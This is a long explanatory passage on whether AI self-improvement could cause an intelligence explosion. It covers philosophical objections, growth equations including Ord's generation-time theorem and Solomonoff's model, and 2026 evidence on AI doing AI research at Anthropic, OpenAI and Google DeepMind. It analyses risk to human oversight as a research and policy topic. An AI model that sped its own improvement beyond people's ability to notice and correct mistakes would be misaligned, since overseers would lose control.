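Thorstad objects that Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with a single observation, the comparison between Turing and an average person. That observation comes from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is not evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and the machines he designed could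 not design anything.

These criticisms seem right. Chalmers had already admitted in his reply that he had no decisive argument, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the thesis. His fallback was that machines could still become faster and more numerous even if intelligence stopped improving. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks it would be as far above people as people are above dogs, if not mice.

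In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defends the argument by treating the rate of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further improvement takes. An explosion happens if optimisation power is high while recalcitrance stays low.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting this into three groups. The first consists of plausible improvements, such as faster hardware or training on the whole Library of Congress, that need not lead to superintelligence. The second restates the hope, for instance by suggesting that a single software insight might be enough. The third is a historical argument in which Bostrom supposes that AI's capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as systems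 get better. Thorstad objects that the effort behind faster chips grew enormously and that faster chips did not make machines proportionally more intelligent.

Thorstad's point about effort is hard to dispute, but he underestimated how much ability was available from existing text. He remarked that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that its knowledge "has only taken us so far". His paper appeared in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and systems trained on enormous amounts of text have since become far more general than most people expected. Those systems are still not superintelligent, so his literal claim stands.

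### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Thorstad does not question the concept of intelligence, but other critics do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller objects that both Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to rank all minds on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this objection. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so equally reasonable formulas could give the same system very different scores. They argue that intelligence therefore has no natural scale on which to plot exponential growth.

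They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, with occasional mistakes that hardly any person would make. The AI of 2026 fits this description well. It proves theorems that generations of mathematicians failed to prove, but no robot can reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

A partial reply is that many useful concepts combine several abilities. Sprinting and high jumping are different skills, but people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, so we can usefully call someone fit. Intelligence could work the same way if its components rise together. They do to some extent in people, but that correlation is poor evidence about machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models score above the human average on IQ tests but lack the general competence that such a score suggests in a person.

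Chalmers gives a better reply by dropping the word "intelligence". He needs only one ability that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with even more. Programming might be such an ability. Any other ability that rises with it, or that the improved systems can build into their creations, will grow too.

This version survives the objection, but its conclusion is weaker. An explosion in programming ability would bring an explosion in science, persuasion or military planning only if those abilities are connected to programming ability. Chalmers calls the strength of such connections an open question, but he suspects there are enough of them to make an explosion interesting. He thinks programming ability is more likely to be linked to scientific ability than to happiness.

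### Tools and culture

Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but no single person can build a modern computer. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. Human techne has improved enormously over recorded history, though human intelligence has changed little. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They conclude that machines would probably overtake human techne over a prolonged period, during which human organisations could keep control of the machines.

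Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, illustrates the limits of individual intelligence with an Arctic expedition. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island, and all of the crew died, although the local Netsilik Inuit considered the place rich in resources. About fifty years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. Their clothing, snow houses and hunting methods had developed over many generations, and nobody could have invented them all in time. Levy calls this accumulation of knowledge cumulative culture and argues that it explains human success better than intelligence does.

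In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding applies a similar idea to engineering. Human ingenuity is only one part of the system that designs new machines, which also includes computers that do calculations no person could. Superhuman abilities have therefore been helping to build better machines for decades, and the result has been steady growth rather than an abrupt explosion.

These arguments expose a weakness in Good's definition. A machine more intelligent than any individual might still be worse at designing chips than the worldwide industry of people, software and factories that now makes them. To speed up progress by itself, the machine would have to outperform that industry or make the people in it much more productive.

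But AI could also use the same culture and tools. Levy accepts this, and Chalmers replies to worries about culture that engineers can build it in. Language models strengthen this reply because they start with much of what people have written and can use software as soon as someone gives them access. They have less access to what people never write down, such as the feel for a machine that a chip factory technician develops over years. The objection is therefore stronger against predictions of rapid progress in manufacturing than in software.

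Levy also hopes that AIs would have a reason to want people to flourish, because groups reason better when their members think differently. Relying on this would be unwise, since AIs might get the same variety of thinking by building different kinds of AI.

### The premises since 2010

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI, and that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. His premise that human-level AI will exist is much more credible now, at least for work at a computer. Several of the objections he discussed now matter much less in practice. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human minds are more than machines. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 make it hard to believe that such a limit keeps machines out of serious mathematics,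 though they do not refute Lucas's reasoning.

The premise about going beyond the human level has gained even more support. Engineers got this far with machine learning, one of the methods Chalmers thought likely to be extendible, and they have kept extending it. Good had the right idea in 1965 when he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", though he expected the machine by 2000. AI passed the best people in chess, Go and parts of mathematics without stalling at their level. This counts against the suggestion that human intelligence is at or near a natural limit, although it has happened only in some fields.

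The evidence for the proportionality thesis is weaker. AI has improved very quickly, but mostly while companies were also hiring more researchers and buying far more computing power. Thorstad would expect a field to need such increases to keep progressing as its problems get harder. AI now writes code and proposes ideas for its successors, so the feedback that Good described has begun. Testing the thesis would require holding computing power and human effort steady to see whether each generation of AI still improved the next by as much as before, but the leading laboratories have kept increasing their computing power.

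## What the equations of self-improvement allow

Chalmers's proportionality thesis covers how much each generation of AI improves on the last but not how long a generation takes. A 10% gain per generation could mean 10% a year or 10% a day. To find out how fast self-improvement might go, researchers write equations that include time. In August 2026 Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, examined the most common ones. He found that they make growth to infinity look easier than it is, because they assume an improved AI starts improving its successor at once.

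### The growth exponent

Let A be the capability of AI, leaving aside for now how anyone would measure it. The simplest equation for feedback is dA/dt = kA, in which A increases at a rate proportional to its size. A then grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of compound interest, and every doubling takes the same time.

The feedback could also be weaker or stronger than this. Economists usually allow for that by raising A to a power, which gives dA/dt = kA^p. The percentage growth rate is then kA^(p − 1). As A rises, percentage growth slows if the growth exponent p is below 1 and speeds up if p is above 1. The table shows what happens when A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year (k = 0.1).

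| Growth exponent p | A reaches 2 | A reaches 4 | A reaches 8 | A reaches 16 | A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | year 8.3 | year 20 | year 36.6 | year 60 | never |
| 1 | year 6.9 | year 13.9 | year 20.8 | year 27.7 | never |
| 1.1 | year 6.7 | year 12.9 | year 18.8 | year 24.2 | year 100 |
| 2 | year 5 | year 7.5 | year 8.75 | year 9.4 | year 10 |

When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, which makes year 10 a mathematical singularity.

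Any exponent above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity, but it may be a long way off. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) shows that with k set to 1, an exponent of 1 + 1/n puts the singularity at time n, so it recedes as the exponent approaches 1. In the table, an exponent of 1.1 puts it a century away. For the first 25 years, the curve is hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth, especially with measures as noisy as those for AI.

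### How AI labour feeds the loop

The exponent depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of ideas, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β), where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The parameter λ (lambda), which is at most 1, reflects what economists call stepping on toes, when people doing research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The parameter β (beta) reflects fishing out, when progress gets harder as technology advances, which Thorstad compares to a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. If β is 0.5, then by the time A has quadrupled, the same number of researchers achieve only half the percentage growth.

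With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows. Jones thought technology had grown exponentially anyway because the population had too.

AI could supply the research labour instead. Suppose it can do research as well as people can, and let A now measure its efficiency, the amount of research labour each unit of computing power supplies. A stock of computing power C then supplies labour L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β). More efficient AI supplies more labour to improve it further. If C stays fixed, p is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β, that is, when extra labour speeds progress more than rising difficulty slows it.

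Forecasters more often quote the returns to research effort, r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines r in a way that here makes it equal to λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then p is 1.2 and r is 1.5. Swapping the two values makes p 0.8 and r about 0.67. p and r cross 1 together but otherwise differ, and Ord uses the letter r for p, which makes them easier to confuse.

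Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find amounts to claiming that β is above zero, but that alone would not prevent an explosion. In the data of Bloom and colleagues, chip research grew 18-fold while chip density, at the steady rate they assumed, rose about three-million-fold. In Jones's equation, this makes β only about a fifth of λ, so growth would have accelerated if every gain in density had brought an equal gain in research labour.

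A similar loop may have operated for most of human history. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which better technology feeds more people, who then come up with more technology. Population in this model follows the equation with p = 2, and Kremer found that the real population's growth rate had risen in proportion to its size. Population has not fitted such a curve since about 1970, because families stopped using extra wealth to have more children. Companies that run AI researchers have less reason to stop using efficiency gains to add more labour.

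Ord points out that this models a labour explosion, because A measures efficiency, not intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but this holds only if AI can already do every part of the research. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI has to become more efficient and take over more kinds of task, both quickly enough. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks people still do slow progress, and if it only takes over more tasks, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more of them.

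### Faster than exponential growth that never reaches infinity

In the power-law equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this need not hold for other equations, using the counterexample dA/dt = A log A. Its percentage growth rate, log A, rises forever, but so slowly that the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These fractions have no finite sum, so infinitely many doublings can't fit into a finite period. In the power-law equation with p equal to 2, the proportions are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 2, so A reaches infinity in a finite time.

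If dA/dt = f(A) and f(A) is always positive, the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value of A to infinity. There is a mathematical singularity only if that integral is finite. When f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite and A grows double-exponentially, as Kurzweil predicts computing will. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also separates growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

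Moravec had found nearly the same equation in 2003, and he also found that squaring the logarithm brings the mathematical singularity back. Ord thinks A log A could describe a research community in which each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had similarly suggested that a network's value to each user might rise with the logarithm of the number of users. But even a slight fishing-out effect would push growth below this narrow zone. Ord says he would have regarded this zone as a footnote if generations of AI took no time.

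### Generation time

AI companies have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Suppose each generation adds A² to A. If A started at 1 and grew continuously at a rate of A² a year, it would be infinite after one year. If each generation takes a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. That is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

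Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions under which growth in steps can still reach infinity. There is a mathematical singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up without bound. When both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date and raise A past every finite level. Without the first condition, only finitely many generations would finish before any given date, and without the second, A would stay below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations.

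Doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two extreme examples. In the first, generation n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it grows to a 620-digit number in four generations, which take just over two units of time. But A never reaches infinity, because the generation times have no finite total. In the second, generation n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. Four generations take A from 1 to about 3, but A reaches infinity after about 100 units of time. The first process is far more worrying, so the theorem is a poor guide to the danger of AI.

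Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If a company released one model a year, and successive models multiplied capability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the doubling time would fall from twelve months to six, three and one and a half, but the generation time would remain one year. Falling doubling times show that growth is faster than exponential, but growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times also fall.

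Some generation times could become much shorter. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep speeding them up. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall all the way to zero. An AI might redesign the software around a model within seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model itself changes. Better pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

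Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result using a continuous equation with a delay. He defines a reproduction number, a concept borrowed from epidemiology, that compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. When the number is above 1, an extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next. More spending can speed up this growth, but only to a limit. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the limit is one doubling every six months.

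### Solomonoff's and Moravec's machines

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth summer study group on AI, published an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial computer scientists, which would shorten the halving time further.

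His equations reach infinity at a date that depends on spending. If the first year's money could buy AI equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, reaching infinity would take about four and a half years. With a hundredth of the money, it would take about 21 years, which is less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

Ord uses a simpler version. Suppose computing speed first doubles in two years and AI does all the research, so that each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The doublings take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on. These times add up to four years, so speed becomes infinite at year 4.

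Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because someone still has to build and test the hardware. The first four doublings take three years and nine months, and the fifth ends at year 4, when capability is 32 times its starting level. From then on it doubles four times a year, reaching 512 times the starting level at year 5. The three-month minimum removes the mathematical singularity, but this is still an intelligence explosion, because each year now brings as many doublings as eight years would at the original pace.

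Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity either. He wrote that infinities in science usually show where equations stop being valid, and he expected the artificial community to grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. This had always required radically new technologies, and he had only "faith" in the ones not yet discovered.

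In an afterthought, Solomonoff suspected that a machine n times as large would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share information in full detail, while human scientists have to talk. But Jones's equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers at most doubles the pace of research. Whether Solomonoff was right about machines is still an open question. If he was, λ could exceed 1, and an explosion could happen even if the other conditions were much less favourable.

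The first model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that people add to the world's knowledge at a steady rate, that computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and that each addition multiplies that speed. When people do nearly all the work, speed grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time. In the second-to-last unit before the mathematical singularity, it grows about 3.7-fold, and in the last unit it becomes infinite. If speed doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, a unit is a little under three years, so people watching only computer speed would get little warning.

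Moravec thought it too optimistic to assume that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing speed, since new knowledge often replaces old. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised by how far he could go before the mathematical singularity disappeared. Growth is exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but it reaches infinity in a finite time if speed rises with the square of knowledge.

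### What A measures

All of these equations assume that A is a number, and the shape of the curve depends on how A is measured. In chess, for example, the same progress can look linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of winning. Whether AI is improving faster than exponentially therefore also depends on the scale.

Claims about infinity depend less on the choice of scale. If A passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm. The logarithmic rescaling that worried Chalmers can turn accelerating growth into steady growth, but it cannot remove a mathematical singularity.

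A quantity can become infinite on one scale while only reaching its maximum on another. Suppose an AI's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. The time it works between failures rises from about 10 hours to 100 to 1,000. If the AI becomes perfectly reliable, that time is infinite, but its success rate is only 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where a 1916 description seemed to break down. Physicists took decades to establish that the problem was in the coordinates.

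Task length, which seemed to be the exponentially growing measure Thorstad asked for, has the same defect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with 50% probability. Tadepalli reports that the horizon of the leading models has doubled every four to seven months. But an infinite horizon would only mean that the model no longer failed at the kinds of task in the test. The model might still be bad at learning from a few examples, and another system might do much harder tasks with much less computing power. METR's test also includes no task longer than 16 hours, so the trend is weak evidence about longer ones.

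Efficiency has a related problem as a measure. Ord doubts that current methods would produce a system that excels at everything, even with unlimited computing power. Much recent progress came from training AI on problems whose answers a program can check, but in many fields nobody can write such a program.

### Ceilings and phases

Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Sandberg compares mathematical singularities in growth models to those in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. A growth model can still be accurate before it reaches its singularity.

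The simplest way to add a ceiling is to subtract a term, as in dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The extra term hardly matters while A is far below K, but growth stops as A approaches K. Ord suggests many places where a ceiling might be. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not win every unbalanced game. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of what physics allows. Training data leave out much that people never write down, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that limited growth in data or computing power may slow software progress. An explosion could also stall early because of a flaw in the AI that started it. Imagining a perfect reasoner is therefore a risky way to predict how AI would behave after an explosion, even for someone confident that the explosion will happen.

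A floor on generation time limits the speed of growth instead of its height. Ord thinks this kind of limit particularly likely, and he finds it plausible that each generation would improve A by a fixed proportion. On these assumptions, an explosion passes through several phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at its old pace.
2. AI does more and more of the research, generations get shorter, and A grows faster than exponentially.
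3. AI does all of it and generations cannot get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Solomonoff's example with the three-month floor goes through the second and third of these phases. The third phase depends on each generation improving by the same proportion. If each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would keep accelerating even with generations of constant length, as in the sequence 2, 6, 42, 1,806. Burtsev expects a slowdown because further progress gets harder as a line of research nears its limits. Eventually the reproduction number falls below 1, and self-amplification ends until someone finds a new approach.

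### Conditions without probabilities

Ord's theorem states what a mathematical singularity requires, but not how likely AI is to meet those requirements. Data from the early stages of an explosion would not settle whether AI will meet them. Suppose A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Someone who assumed a power law would conclude that p was above 1 and that A would become infinite on some future date. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. Any finite stretch of data fits both kinds of curve, because whether A becomes infinite depends on how it grows later.

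It is also hard to tell whether AI is causing the acceleration. Burtsev notes that a laboratory can progress quickly just by spending more, while a loop that has started to amplify itself may at first look like ordinary progress. Measuring one laboratory may not be enough. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each extra gain at one leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.5 of one at its rival. Neither could sustain growth alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2.

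The choice of equation can determine in advance whether a model allows explosive growth. Sandberg observes that economists often pick equations that rule it out because they consider it unrealistic. He thinks that is a mistake, since a model that reaches infinity may still describe the years before it does.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises a July interview in which Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He thought rising complexity or fundamental limits might make progress level off even if AI could replace the full range of human research skills. This opinion doesn't follow from his theorem. Tadepalli does use his equations to calculate a probability, with estimates from recent AI progress as inputs, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

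Self-improvement could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve didn't change. A steady tenfold speed-up would leave people a tenth of the time to notice and correct mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years, which also doesn't require a mathematical singularity. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

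## How much AI research was done by AI in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 21 coauthors, reviews the evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own research and development (R&D). Chan and the coauthors conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research.

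### A workforce that builds its successors

The paper describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, because they can do more of the work and do it faster, and the larger workforce then builds even better systems.

AI could supply a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, or between two million and 200 million if the number of tokens per run is off by a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. But the estimate holds only if AI matches top researchers, costs no more to run than today's models, and gets all the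 computing power OpenAI now uses to serve its customers.

An automated workforce could also grow quickly. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because software has improved. Chan and colleagues calculate that if efficiency keeps improving at the current pace, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

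They list four frictions that could slow the loop:

- **Diminishing returns.** Ideas get harder to find, and additional researchers duplicate each other's work.
- **Computing power and data.** Researchers need computing power to run experiments and data to train models.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** A few jobs that only people can do could hold up everything else.
- **Processes that take time.** A large training run can last three months or more, however clever its designers are.

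The evidence on most of these limits is thin. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, but models can also learn from their own attempts where a program can check the answers. This suits AI research better than biology, where checking answers takes slow, expensive experiments. In theory, fast enough automation could overcome the limits set by tasks that are hard to automate, but nobody has good data on which tasks those are. Companies can avoid some long training runs by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how far this can go. Chan and colleagues have estimates that bear directly on the loop for only two of the limits, diminishing returns and computing power.

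### From r to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues take their values for r, the returns to research effort, from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated them from historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the data for two of the three subfields are also compatible with progress that fades.

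The estimates could also be biased. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Computing power was growing rapidly in the same years, and some ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more when computing power is plentiful. Bigger computers may therefore explain some of the progress attributed to researchers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

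To see how fast progress might become, Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research and that neither computing power nor data runs short. They average the estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 for the effect of extra labour and β = 1.01 for the rising difficulty of ideas. The growth rate of software efficiency then rises as efficiency to the power 0.39, the difference between the two. The rest is arithmetic:

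1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
2. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
3. Better software now doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. The nine doublings therefore take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, which adds up to about 17 months.

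After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The λ value of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, while economists usually assume that they would at most double it. Lowering λ changes the result fairly little. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The result depends much more on r. If λ is 1 and r is 0.73, the bottom of one of the intervals, each doubling would take about 30% longer than the last, and progress would slow down even though AI did all the work.

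### How much of the work AI does

No company is close to full automation, but AI's share of the work rose quickly in 2026. Using Anthropic's figures, Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write that it was above 90% by November.

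Anthropic also estimates who leads its research and development, using a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It puts more than 90% of the work at or above "AI collaborates", where agents do large parts of a task under close direction. At the next level, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. AI led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from about 1% when the series began. Pistillo and colleagues date that start to February, while Chan and colleagues date it to March.

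OpenAI measures how long its agents run. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of running time, spread over many agents, for every eight hours of human work. Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure was 5.7 by November. Because the measure counts only running time, an agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

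OpenAI found that its agents had become more successful at tasks of every length, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

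Outside tests also show uneven ability. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to turn a raw language model into one that follows instructions. Rank and colleagues, who introduced the test in March 2026, reported that the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions released by the models' developers. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than for the main programme.

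### Why AI can write most of the code without speeding up progress much

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code takes 30 of them, deciding what to try and interpreting the results take another 30, and the team spends the remaining 40 waiting for experiments. If agents write all the code ten times as fast, the project takes 73 days, so progress is 37% faster. Even instant coding would make it only 43% faster. To double the pace, the 60 days of coding, deciding and interpreting would have to shrink to 10.

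The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Anthropic's model Claude was producing more code, the time people needed to review it became the constraint. Pistillo and colleagues cite another Anthropic finding, that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for human input.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much human work it replaces. If programmers write as many lines as before and agents add nine lines for each of theirs, AI's share is 90%, but the agents have replaced none of the programmers' work. The extra code may be useful, but often nobody would have paid a person to write it. A typical Anthropic engineer merges about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the company concedes that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, according to Mentat's *The lab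 that wants a brake*.

In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa suggests several reasons for such a gap. AI may write longer code for the same function. It may speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Because they enjoy working with agents, researchers may also produce code that adds nothing to their research. The note is Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

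Estimates of how much more productive researchers would have to become to double the overall pace vary widely. Kwa guesses about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about five times and cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that implies about eight. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it was observing, or about 40 times. The measures differ somewhat, but not enough to explain a tenfold disagreement. If Kwa is right, a company could double its pace with agents only a little better than those of mid-2026, whereas on Anthropic's estimate it would need something close to full automation.

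### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence of an actual speed-up comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

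METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

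METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which on the 1.9 estimate would mean that AI alone raised the pace by about 70%. Outsiders cannot check this figure, which matters most for an intelligence explosion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

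Anthropic was more cautious in public, saying in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

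Asking employees is not a reliable alternative. A May review by METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Newer models, however, do seem to speed programmers up.

Google DeepMind reported a different result from Anthropic's. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), in October the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an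 interview published by The News International on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate, as chip companies kept needing more researchers. Progress would then look steady even though AI was contributing a lot. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to support the remark, so it is much weaker evidence than the October report.

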